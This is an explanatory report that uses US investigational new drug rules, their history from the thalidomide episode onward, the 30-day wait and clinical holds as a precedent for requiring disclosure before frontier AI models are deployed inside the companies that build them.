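# Investigational new drug rules as a precedent for disclosure before internal AI deployment

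## What are the two kinds of rule being compared?

A company must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the United States agency that regulates medicines, before it tests an unapproved drug in people. The company then waits 30 days before anyone takes the drug. It usually applies for permission to sell the drug years later, and most drugs never reach that stage. Several laws define frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, by the computing power used to train them. Unlike the IND rules, the rules for these models mostly impose their heaviest reporting duties when a developer releases one. By then the developer's staff may have worked with the model for weeks or months, and a few outside companies may also have had access to it.

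A drug regulator hears of a new drug before the first person takes it, while an AI regulator may not receive a full report on a model until customers get it. Kwon and Casper (2026) drew attention to this contrast in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, pointing out that drug companies must give the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing, when people understand the risks least.

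### The path of a drug

Before a drug is tested in humans, researchers check in the laboratory whether the molecule has a useful biological effect and give it to animals to see how toxic it is. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, an explanatory page for drug developers, the agency's role begins when the sponsor wants to move from animals to humans. (The sponsor is whoever initiates a trial and takes responsibility for it, usually a drug company but sometimes a university, a public agency or a single doctor.) At that point the molecule "changes in legal status" and becomes subject to the rules for new drugs.

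The sponsor then files the IND, with its animal data, manufacturing details and plans for the first trials. Filing exposes nobody to anything. Human exposure starts with Phase 1, normally the first time the drug enters a human body, and grows from there. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives the usual figures:

| Phase | Participants | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
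|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | About 25–30% |

In Phase 1, researchers look for a tolerable dose and for acute side effects. Phase 2 adds safety data and early evidence on whether the drug works in people with the disease. Phase 3 is meant to establish whether the drug brings a benefit, and because it is larger and longer, it also provides most of the safety data, including on rare side effects. A sponsor with adequate results, ordinarily from two large controlled trials, can then file a marketing application, the request to sell the drug. After approval, the drug reaches ordinary patients.

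Multiplying the three shares in the table gives a rough estimate that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. If the FDA first learned of a drug through its marketing application, it would never learn of the other ninety-odd, although hundreds of people might have taken some of them. It would learn of the successful ones roughly two to six years after the first human dose.

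### The path of a frontier model

No law fixes the stages of developing and deploying an AI model in this way, and developers overlap them more freely than drug companies can. The stages still usually follow a recognizable order.

An AI model's development starts with training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers using a very large body of text and other data. Later rounds of training shape how it behaves as an assistant. Few people deal with the model at this stage, though developers save copies along the way and try them out. During or after training, employees test what the unreleased model can do, sometimes using "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safeguards. Outside evaluators, including government bodies, may also test it. The risk at this point is mainly to the testers and to any computers they have connected the model to.

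In internal deployment, a company's employees use the model to write code, run experiments, produce training data or evaluate other models. The users may be the company's whole staff, but a model that helps build its successor can also affect everyone who later uses the successor. Clinical trials have no close counterpart to this stage. A sponsor may not commercially distribute or test-market a drug that is still under investigation, whereas an AI company can profit from its model's work long before it has a customer for the model.

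The developer may next grant partner access, letting a limited set of outside organisations use the model, so that it can affect their systems and clients. Public release makes the model available to customers in general, so it can also affect anyone they use it on.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described how it deployed Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time with any model, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use, to make sure that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating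 systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. It announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, with no general release planned.

So the model was checked before its first real use. The check lasted a day, whereas the FDA has a month to review an investigational new drug application, and the company that wanted to use the model also judged the result.

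Other models have been kept inside the company for longer or shorter periods before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put this period at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5, they cite three weeks of outside safety testing before release and note that testing inside the company may have lasted longer. They suspect these periods have become shorter, but for many recent models nobody outside the company knows how long they were.

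The last two stages don't always come one after the other, either. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a single underlying model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Claude Fable 5 became generally available with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners. A rule based on "release" has to specify which of these events counts.

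Researchers also disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that the developer sells to the public but also uses to generate training data or evaluate new models. They count a model as internally deployed if it does work that materially shapes the company's research, development or infrastructure. Delaney and colleagues include internal versions of public models that have greater abilities, wider access or weaker filters than the version on sale. The disagreement matters a good deal for reporting that continues after release but less for the period before release, because an unreleased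 model that is already doing a company's research meets all of these definitions.

### Notice, publication and permission

"Disclosure" can refer to different acts, and people often conflate them when arguing about an "FDA for AI". A company can give notice by telling a regulator what it is about to do. It can publish by telling everyone. Or it can request permission by giving the regulator evidence and waiting for it to agree before going ahead.

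The marketing application is a request for permission. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls this arrangement "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to run experiments on its product before marketing it, then decides from the results whether to allow marketing. Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA at length, treats the combination of required experiments and a veto as the core of what people mean by FDA-style regulation.

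An investigational new drug application (IND) is mainly a notice to the FDA, which has the power to stop the trial. The word "application" is misleading because it suggests that somebody has to grant it. The binding text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application*, treats "IND" as synonymous with "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug". The exemption is from the general ban on shipping a drug across state lines before the FDA has approved it for sale. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving the IND. The FDA objects by issuing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already running. Anything else the FDA tells the sponsor about the filing is advice, which the sponsor may ignore.

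Under a notice rule the regulator must act to stop an activity, whereas under a permission rule it must act before the activity can start. If overworked reviewers never reach a file, the trial goes ahead on day 31 under a notice rule but waits under a permission rule. It could fairly be said that a sponsor who cannot start over the FDA's objection needs its permission in effect, and the agency's public guide, *Step 3*, even lists "approval to begin clinical trials" as one of the two possible responses to an IND. But the drug regulations contain both kinds of rule. For trials that involve an exception from informed consent, the Code of Federal Regulations requires prior written authorisation from the FDA, a provision that would be pointless if every IND already required it.

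The review before a trial also has a narrower purpose than the review before sale. When a sponsor proposes a Phase 1 trial, the FDA concentrates on whether the trial is safe enough for its subjects. The FDA assesses later whether the drug works, and trials are run partly to find that out.

The same distinctions apply to AI. A system card is a publication, and the one for Mythos Preview came out after six weeks of internal use. Charnock and colleagues recommend separating notice from publication by giving the public a high-level summary and giving regulators and trusted outside evaluators a fuller confidential report, because details of a company's safeguards could help someone get around them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework through which developers could give the federal government access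 to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". It expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Unlike the IND's compulsory 30-day wait before first human use, this period is optional and comes before partner access, when internal deployment may be well under way.

### Who made the comparison

The idea of an FDA for AI predates the argument about internal deployment. Carpenter traces it to Andrew Tutt's 2017 proposal for an "FDA for Algorithms" and to a 2023 congressional hearing at which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime for large-scale deployment. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, published *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper on applying FDA-style oversight to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. In May 2026,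 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked about releasing models only once they have been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

Hassett's version borrows from the marketing application, in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. This kind of approval rule can leave a gap in the oversight of internal deployment. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, concedes that a firm could covertly deploy a model for internal purposes in breach of its certification.

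Kwon and Casper draw on the part of drug law that applies before a drug is sold. They are concerned with what outsiders can see. A product on the market generates complaints, press coverage and independent research, so a regulator learns something about it even if the company doesn't cooperate. A model used inside a company generates none of these signals. They mention drug trials in passing, alongside nuclear plants with government inspectors on site, as cases in which regulators can see what is happening before the public is exposed. They also blame the gap in AI rules on assumptions inherited from product regulation, including the assumption that duties begin when a product enters the market. Drug law fits that explanation poorly, because it is about as clear a case of product regulation as exists, yet it imposes a separate duty years before a drug reaches the market.

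Stix and colleagues had looked at drugs the year before, in a review of how other safety-critical industries handle products before sale. They gave more attention to biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, which they judged closer to AI in how fast, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. So not all researchers who want oversight of internal deployment prefer the drug trial as a model.

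### Whether release comes too late

Lawyers call the event that sets off a legal duty its trigger. A duty triggered by public release cannot cover anything that goes wrong before release, and it never applies to a model that the company uses only internally or shares only with partners. The question is whether public release is too late a trigger.

Existing law partly covers the period before release. Laws in California and New York call for regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment is still an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). But periodic summaries don't provide advance notice. The six weeks between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement could fall entirely between two quarterly reports.

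Whether an earlier trigger is worth having depends on two things. The first is whether serious harm or a hard-to-reverse decision can happen while a model is still inside the company. Drugs can clearly cause harm at the equivalent stage, since the first dose in a Phase 1 trial can injure a volunteer. The second is whether a regulator who knew in advance could do anything useful in the time available.

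## Why does drug law act before the first human trial?

For 24 years, the disclosure requirement in American drug law applied at the point of sale, roughly where most AI rules apply now. The requirement followed a mass poisoning in 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infection, without testing it on animals or people. The solvent was toxic, and more than 100 people died, according to the historian Suzanne White Junod in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which for the first time made companies send the FDA safety data on a new drug before marketing it.

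Under the 1938 law, the FDA had 60 days to object to a new drug, or 180 if it extended the deadline. A company that had heard nothing by the sixtieth day could start selling. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who joined the agency in 1960, recalled in an oral history for the FDA that reviewers got a reminder on day 59, for fear that "somebody being asleep at the switch" would let a drug onto the market. The IND still lets a company proceed if the FDA doesn't object in time, but in 1938 Congress applied this rule only to sales.

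The 1938 law let a manufacturer send an unapproved drug to doctors it considered "qualified experts", as long as the label warned that the drug was under investigation, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. The law also gave the FDA authority to write rules for investigational drugs, but Junod finds that the agency didn't use it to regulate trials until 1961. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said that what companies called research in those years was a company physician dropping off samples with a local doctor, who would write back that eight patients had tried the drug and "got along fine".

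People in the field knew about this gap before it led to a scandal. Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in 1958, at first mainly about prices. In testimony that Junod quotes, the pharmacologist Louis Lasagna called it "shocking" that companies could give patients experimental drugs without any FDA oversight. Kefauver's bill made little progress.

### Thalidomide in the United States

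Thalidomide was a sedative that had been sold widely in Europe since about 1957. The American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The FDA gave the file to Kelsey, its newest medical officer, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. Merrell had included about thirty doctors' reports, many of which Kelsey thought were more like testimonials than studies. The reviewers told Merrell that the application was incomplete, and when Merrell resubmitted it, they found it incomplete again.

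Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had developed painful nerve damage after months on the drug. She reasoned that a fetus might be exposed for just as long, and she asked Merrell what it knew about use in pregnancy. The company had studied its use only in late pregnancy. It offered to put a warning on the label and kept pressing for approval in time for the Christmas season, when sedatives sold best.

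On 30 November 1961 Merrell's liaison telephoned Kelsey to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* points out that Merrell did not withdraw its American application even then. The company withdrew it in March 1962.

The 1938 law kept thalidomide from going on sale in the United States. But Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant. The company called this a clinical trial, but it instructed its sales representatives to present the drug as practically approved and get doctors used to it, according to instructions the FDA later obtained.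 Some doctors were told they need not worry much about keeping records.

The FDA knew almost nothing of this, although it had been reviewing the drug for more than a year and Kelsey had even asked who was using it. When the nerve damage became known, the agency requested the names of investigators whose patients had taken thalidomide for about four months or more, which gave Merrell an excuse to leave out everyone else. Merrell's list had thirty or forty names, perhaps one in thirty of the doctors who had the drug.

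The short list also slowed the recall. In December 1961 Merrell sent its first warning letter only to a limited group, including the investigators named in its application. The FDA assumed this group was everyone Merrell had supplied. It became suspicious in March, when Merrell mentioned a later letter to "all" recipients, and demanded the full list in April. Inspectors then had to visit more than a thousand doctors to collect leftover tablets and ask about pregnant patients. Merrell reported its own recall complete on 20 July 1962, nearly eight months after the call from Germany.

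Bad information about distribution also misled at least one scientist. H. Weicker, who was investigating the deformities in Germany, wrote to American medical centres asking whether they had seen similar cases. Only one had, in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. Weicker had been led to believe that thalidomide was on general sale in America. That should have produced cases all over the country, so he discounted the Cincinnati reports.

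Sources disagree about the number of American children harmed. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia counts seventeen, all children of patients in the trial. Kelsey, who was closer to the investigation, also recalled about seventeen cases, but said that in roughly half of them the mother had got the drug overseas, which leaves eight to ten from Merrell's tablets. She thought the count was incomplete because records were poor and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

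An earlier filing might not have exposed the danger. Animals tolerated large doses of thalidomide, and the FDA's pharmacologist thought the drug looked good overall, though he questioned how well the body absorbed it. A reviewer in 1959 could reasonably have let a small trial begin. But the agency would have known about the trial and could have asked why a sleeping pill needed a thousand investigators. It would also have known whom to contact when reports of harm came from Germany. Because the rule was tied to sale, the agency lacked this information about the drug's early use. A rule tied to public release can similarly miss an AI model that a developer's partners already have.

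### Notice and consent, 1962 and 1963

Newspapers reported the recall in July 1962 after Kefauver, whose bill was losing momentum, alerted them to it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments passed within months, and Kelsey remembered the vote as unanimous.

The amendments abolished the 60-day default for sales. A company now needed the FDA's positive approval and had to show that its drug was effective as well as safe. The amendments also required investigators to obtain consent from trial subjects. Senator Jacob Javits added this provision late in the process because FDA inspectors had found that many patients given thalidomide had no idea it was experimental, and that some of their doctors had been confused about its status too.

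The advance notice came mainly through regulation. Even before Congress finished the law, the FDA had begun using its neglected 1938 authority to bar human testing until earlier studies could predict that people could take a drug safely, according to Junod. The 1963 investigational drug rules then created the IND, which required a company to send the FDA its chemistry and animal data, a description of the proposed trials, and the investigators' names and qualifications before testing a drug in people. The company also had to add the names of new investigators as they joined, report at least once a year, and tell the agency immediately of any alarming side effect. Kelsey, who became head of the branch that reviewed these filings, called the duty to file before human testing the greatest change of all.

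The FDA could also stop a trial. Herbert Ley, then its commissioner, told a Senate subcommittee in 1969 that the agency had to order a halt when a sponsor did not follow proper safeguards. *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Lemke, 1979), a report for the Senate, lists the grounds for ending an IND, including false data, unsafe tests, improper commercialisation and failure to report adverse effects.

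The rules did not work smoothly at first. Kelsey's branch had twelve or thirteen physicians and began with two or three hundred filings, because drugs already being tested needed them too. By the mid-1970s it was receiving six to nine hundred a year. A few years after thalidomide, companies distributed dimethyl sulfoxide, a solvent they were testing as a medicine, to large numbers of doctors. Companies had a duty to name their investigators, but Kelsey said that the agency once again learned only afterwards who had received the drug.

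### The 30-day wait

Notice alone doesn't give a regulator time to act. If a sponsor could file on Monday and dose its first volunteer on Tuesday, reviewers would be reading about a trial that had already begun.

The FDA probably added the waiting period some time after the first IND rules, and by August 1979 at the latest. Kelsey's detailed list of the 1963 requirements doesn't include a wait, which suggests that it came later. This is weak evidence, because Lemke's outline of the IND process also leaves out the wait, even though it existed by then. In August 1979 the federal health department published research rules in the Federal Register with a section headed "Investigational new drug 30-day delay requirement".

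*Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* explains that the 30-day wait was meant to give the FDA time to read the file. In its *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), the agency said it used the 30 days to make sure a trial would not expose its subjects to unreasonable risks. If reviewers were worried, or needed more information to judge, they told the sponsor not to start. In 90 percent of cases the research could proceed within the 30 days.

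The wait applied only before a trial began. Once the trial was running, a sponsor could change its direction or scope considerably without advance notice. GAO, Congress's auditor, wanted even the initial 30-day safety reviews to be more rigorous, and its report *Improvements Needed in Clinical Testing of Anticancer Drugs* (1983) called on the FDA to document them.

### The 1987 rewrite

Most of the pressure in the 1970s was to loosen the rules. Industry complained throughout the decade that regulation was delaying new drugs, and in 1979 the drug investigator Gilbert McMahon told Congress that federal rules had become so "pervasive, picayune and difficult" that American companies were first studying many of their discoveries abroad. Donald Kennedy, the FDA's commissioner, replied that the slowdown in new drugs had begun before 1962 and had mostly scientific causes.

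The Reagan administration took up the complaint. The FDA drafted its 1983 proposal while overseen by a presidential task force on regulatory relief. The proposal conceded that sponsors were submitting far more detail on Phase 1 trials than the regulations required. Applications for conventional drugs were usually at least twice as long as those for biological products such as vaccines, although the same regulations governed both. Sponsors did this work even though only about one in five of the drugs would ever reach a marketing application.

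The final version, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), therefore loosened the early review but kept the waiting period before trials could begin. It also made the clinical hold a formal procedure, partly to restrain the FDA's use of it. For years the agency had been telling sponsors not to start trials, and the regulations now defined when it could do so. It could hold a Phase 1 trial only if the trial presented an "unreasonable and significant risk" to its subjects. In Phases 2 and 3, it could also hold a study too badly designed to show whether the drug was safe and effective. A division director had to approve every hold.

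The FDA received more than 50 comments, including from drug makers, professional societies and consumer organisations. Several objected that the word "application" was misleading. The agency kept the word because nearly everybody already used it, but added the definition that equates an IND with a "notice".

Critics disagreed more sharply about study design. One argued that a badly designed experiment exposes people to risk for nothing and is "by definition, unsafe", so the FDA should check the science even in Phase 1. Others said the FDA should not stop any trial on scientific grounds alone. The FDA kept the split between early and late phases. It admitted that a few poor Phase 1 studies might now go ahead, but thought this unlikely and not very dangerous, since it would still have reviewed them for safety. It also thought that perfecting the design of trials that mostly led nowhere was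 not worth the resources.

Sponsors also wanted more protection against holds. One commenter asked for 48 hours' warning of a hold imposed for safety reasons and more for any other hold. Another accepted immediate holds where people were in danger but wanted all others to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused both requests. It said its reviewers had only 30 days before a trial could start, and a procedure that quick had to stay informal. But it promised to try to settle problems by discussion first, and to explain every hold in writing within 30 days.

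One commenter wanted sponsors to submit raw data so that reviewers, who had a month to decide, could check a company's interpretation for themselves. The FDA thought that routine raw data would overwhelm its reviewers with irrelevant material, so it asked instead for detailed information on the most important animal tests and on any previous human use. It conceded that nobody could sensibly plan four or five years of trials at the outset, and required sponsors to describe their research plans only for the coming year.

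The most radical proposal, a "dual track" system, would have let a sponsor send its first IND to a private outside review board instead of to the FDA. Supporters said that the FDA tended to "overregulate" early trials and that outside experts would stick to patient safety. Opponents feared that companies would shop around for a permissive board or fund the institution that ran it. They also doubted that the system would save time, since the FDA already worked quickly. Twelve comments opposed the boards and six supported them. The FDA left them out of the final rule and asked for further views on a pilot.

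### The 1997 statute

After the rewrite, the wait and the hold still rested on regulations, which the FDA could revise again. The Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 put both into statute, so removing either would now take an act of Congress. Sponsors also got part of what they had asked for ten years earlier. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds; Confirmation of Effective Date* (1999) brought into force a rule under which a sponsor that has fully answered the FDA's objections can ask it to lift a hold, and the agency must reply in writing within 30 days.

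## What must a drug sponsor file, and what happens in the 30 days?

The current rules, most of which date from the 1987 rewrite, are in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They require an IND for any "clinical investigation" of an investigational new drug.

### What triggers the filing

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a clinical investigation is any experiment that gives a drug to at least one person or otherwise uses the drug with a human subject. An experiment is any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in ordinary medical practice. A single dose given to one patient or healthy volunteer is therefore enough.

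Neither definition mentions money, so a company that gives its drug away has to file, and so does a university that never plans to sell anything. A sponsor that wants to charge trial participants for the drug needs the FDA's written authorisation first. It must show that the drug might have a significant advantage over existing treatments, that the trial data are essential for approval or a significant labelling change, and that the drug costs so much to supply that the trial could not go ahead without charging. Even then, it may recover only direct costs, such as raw materials and shipping, not research spending. A sponsor also may not prolong a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval, so it cannot keep a trial going as a substitute for putting the drug on the market.

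Part 312 has no exemption for a sponsor's employees, so a company whose own chemists volunteer to take the first tablets needs an IND, as it would for any other trial. The definitions mention employees only as people who might run a trial. If a company starts a trial and has its staff conduct it, the company is the sponsor and the staff are the investigators. The lack of an exemption may be the most important feature of the filing trigger for the comparison with AI, because a drug company cannot avoid filing by keeping the drug inside the company.

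A sponsor does not need an IND for laboratory and animal work if it follows the rules for shipping drugs meant only for such tests. It can therefore spend years making a molecule and testing it on cells and rats before it has to file.

Many studies of drugs already on sale are also exempt. To qualify, a study must meet five conditions. The sponsor must not intend to use the results to support a new use or another significant change to the label. If the drug is a prescription medicine, the study must not be meant to support a significant change in its advertising. The study must not significantly increase the drug's risks through a different dose, route or group of patients. It must follow the rules on ethics review and consent. It must not be used to promote or commercialise the drug for the use under study. A hospital comparing two approved blood pressure drugs at their normal doses, out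 of scientific interest, would probably not need an IND, but it probably would if it gave one drug at five times the normal dose.

So a commercial purpose can matter for a marketed drug, though not for a new one. Part 312 doesn't apply when a doctor prescribes an approved drug for an unapproved use to treat a patient.

There are a few narrower exemptions, including one for certain blood-testing products that doctors use to confirm a diagnosis made by another, established test. The FDA advises sponsors on doubtful cases, and its guidance *Investigational New Drug Applications (INDs)* explains which human studies can go ahead without a filing, although the agency suspended part of that guidance in 2015. The FDA refuses applications for marketed-drug studies that are exempt, so sponsors of those studies can't file just to be safe.

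### What the filing contains

A company testing a new molecule has to send the following material.

| Part of the IND | What the sponsor provides |
|---|---|
| Cover sheet | The names of the sponsor and the people responsible for monitoring the trial and reviewing safety, with a commitment not to start until the IND is in effect |
| General plan | The reason for the research, the trials planned for the coming year, the estimated number of patients and any severe risks the sponsor expects |
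| Protocols | The design of each planned trial, including who may take part, the doses, the safety monitoring and the investigators' qualifications |
| Investigator's brochure | A summary for the doctors running the trial of the drug's known effects, possible side effects and necessary precautions |
| Manufacturing data | The drug's ingredients, its maker, how the maker produces and tests it, and evidence that it stays stable for the length of the trial |
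| Animal and laboratory data | How the drug acts, how the body absorbs and removes it, and what harm it does at different doses |
| Previous human experience | Earlier trials or sales anywhere in the world, including any withdrawal for safety reasons |

A sponsor must also file the relevant studies if the drug acts on the mind or people might abuse it. If the drug is radioactive, the sponsor must file enough data to calculate how much radiation the body will absorb.

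The amount of detail required depends on how new the drug is, what its known risks are and how far testing has progressed. A Phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline, with an estimate of the number of participants, the reasons for excluding people and a dosing plan. It needs full detail only on matters critical to safety, such as checks on blood chemistry. Phase 2 and 3 protocols must describe every aspect of the study. The FDA expects manufacturing methods to change during development and doesn't ask for final specifications at the start.

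The requirements for animal toxicology are stricter. The sponsor must summarise the harmful effects and supply a full table of data from each study meant mainly to show that the trial is safe. It must state whether the laboratory followed the federal standards for such work. It must also identify the people who evaluated the results and concluded that human testing was reasonably safe, and give their qualifications. The FDA therefore starts its review with the sponsor's own safety judgement and knows who made it.

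Sponsors often send more than this. Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the FDA's centre for biological products, wrote in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (FDA, 2026) that companies "routinely over-submit data" because they fear clinical holds and the guidance wasn't written specifically for Phase 1. In June the FDA (2026) clarified its requirements for manufacturing data and estimated that companies could save 6 to 12 months by producing only what a first trial needs. The agency had also complained about excess detail in 1983. Reducing the written minimum evidently doesn't help much if sponsors believe it is safer to submit more.

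### How animal results set the first dose

Before a drug's first human trial, nobody knows how people will react to it, so the sponsor uses animal data to work out a cautious starting dose. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) sets out the usual method for healthy adult volunteers, which the agency's training slides also outline.

The sponsor first finds the "no observed adverse effect level" in each animal species. This is the highest dose tested that did not significantly increase harmful effects compared with a control group. It then converts that dose into a human equivalent. Matching milligrams per kilogram of body weight would be misleading, because small animals generally need more of a drug for their weight to get the same effect. The sponsor normally picks the species with the lowest human equivalent dose and divides by a safety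 factor:

Maximum starting dose = human equivalent dose in the most sensitive species ÷ safety factor

Drug K is a painkiller invented for this example. Rats tolerate 30 milligrams per kilogram without a significant increase in harmful effects, and dogs tolerate 15. The standard conversion divides the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8, giving human equivalents of about 4.8 and 8.3 milligrams per kilogram. Rats therefore count as the more sensitive species, even though they tolerated twice the dose. Dividing the rat figure by the usual safety factor of 10 gives a maximum starting dose of 0.48 milligrams per kilogram, or about 29 milligrams for a 60-kilogram person. The sponsor might start at 25 milligrams and raise the dose in later groups if the first volunteers are well.

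The most sensitive species isn't always the right one to use, because some biological drugs act on a target that may be missing or different in a given animal, and even a very large dose may then have no effect. For these drugs, the sponsor may choose a species by testing in the laboratory whether the drug binds to that species' version of the target and works there. The calculation also depends on animals showing the kind of harm that people would suffer. Animals tolerated large doses of thalidomide, so a safety factor applied to those results would have given little protection to a human fetus.

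### The wait

An IND goes into effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold. It can go into effect sooner if the FDA tells the sponsor that the trial may begin. The FDA tells the sponsor in writing when it received the IND. Investigators may not give anyone the drug until the IND is in effect. The sponsor may ship the drug to the investigators named in the IND after the same 30 days, or earlier if the FDA agrees.

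Sponsors don't need an approval letter, though they do look out for one. *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing*, an October 2026 guest column by Nguyen in a trade magazine, describes the 30-day period as ending with either a "safe to proceed" notice or a hold letter. But if neither arrives, the IND still takes effect on day 30, and a sponsor that also has approval from an ethics board can start the trial.

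To sell a new drug, by contrast, a company needs the FDA's positive approval, however long the agency takes. Congress abolished the 60-day default for sales in 1962. If a reviewer misses the deadline on an IND, a few dozen closely monitored people may be exposed to a drug that should have stayed in the laboratory, whereas a missed deadline under the old sales rule could have exposed people across the country.

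The FDA can also contact the sponsor during the 30 days to ask for data or point out a problem. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, it must try to resolve a problem through discussion before ordering a hold. Some sponsors complain that FDA staff have contacted them on day 29 and urged them to withdraw the IND, with little explanation. Their complaints appear in a Senate committee report covered by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

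A sponsor may withdraw an IND at any time "without prejudice", meaning it can file again. But a new IND would start a new 30-day period, and a sponsor that withdraws has no hold order to appeal. If such calls are common, the number of formal holds would understate how often the FDA stops a trial from starting. The committee's account comes from sponsors, though, who have an obvious interest in the matter. A late call could also spare a company a formal hold on a file that wasn't ready.

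### Clinical holds

When the FDA puts a proposed trial on hold, nobody in the trial may take the drug. If the trial is already running, no new subjects may start taking it, and patients already on it should stop unless the FDA specifically lets them continue for their own safety.

The FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial on any of five grounds:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
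- The investigators don't have the training and experience to run it.
- The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The IND doesn't contain enough of the required information to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring.

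The last of these protects people's access to trials. It has exceptions, such as when the sponsor is running another trial that includes the excluded group.

The 30-day default is tolerable largely because the FDA can stop a trial when the sponsor hasn't provided enough information to judge how dangerous the drug is. If the FDA had to show that the drug was dangerous, a sponsor could submit little evidence, wait a month and begin. The sponsor therefore has to supply the evidence, even though the FDA has to act by the deadline. This also helps explain why companies send too much.

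The FDA can hold a Phase 2 or 3 study on any of these grounds, or because its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". It can also hold a study that lacks the controls needed for reliable results if, for example, the study is drawing patients away from a better trial or the drug is already approved for the same use in the same patients.

A hold may cover every trial under an IND or only some of them, because Part 312 allows an order to apply to "one or more" of the investigations. ACRO (2026), a trade association for companies that run trials for sponsors, distinguishes complete from partial holds, though Part 312 doesn't use those words. In practice, a partial hold can also stop part of a single trial. For example, the FDA might let volunteers take low doses while it waits for more animal data on higher ones.

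The FDA can impose a hold by telephone. It must say which studies the hold covers and briefly explain the reason for it, then send a fuller written explanation within 30 days. Some sponsors told the Senate committee that the FDA quotes standard regulatory language in these explanations and doesn't say what is wrong with their trial. That would be a serious fault, because a sponsor has to answer the FDA's objections to get the hold lifted.

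To restart a trial on hold, the sponsor must ask the FDA in writing to lift the hold and respond to all the issues the agency raised. Once it receives a complete response, the FDA has 30 calendar days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. If the FDA misses this deadline, the trial still can't go ahead until the agency tells the sponsor that the hold is over. This differs from the initial 30-day review, after which a trial can start if the FDA hasn't acted.

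A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider, normally starting with the division that reviewed the IND. For scientific disputes, it can ask to meet with more senior officials and suggest that the FDA consult outside experts. The agency may also refer major questions to one of its advisory committees, but throughout this process the FDA itself decides whether to lift the hold.

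If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive. After five years of inactivity, the agency may terminate it. Termination is usually slower than a hold because the FDA has to propose it first and give the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the agency rejects the sponsor's explanation, the sponsor can have a hearing. The agency can terminate at once if the trial presents an immediate and substantial danger to people's health.

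### New trials under an old IND

An IND can cover many trials over many years. Before starting a new trial, the sponsor must send the FDA the protocol and get approval from the responsible ethics board, in either order. Once it has done both, it may begin without another 30-day wait, in principle on the same day.

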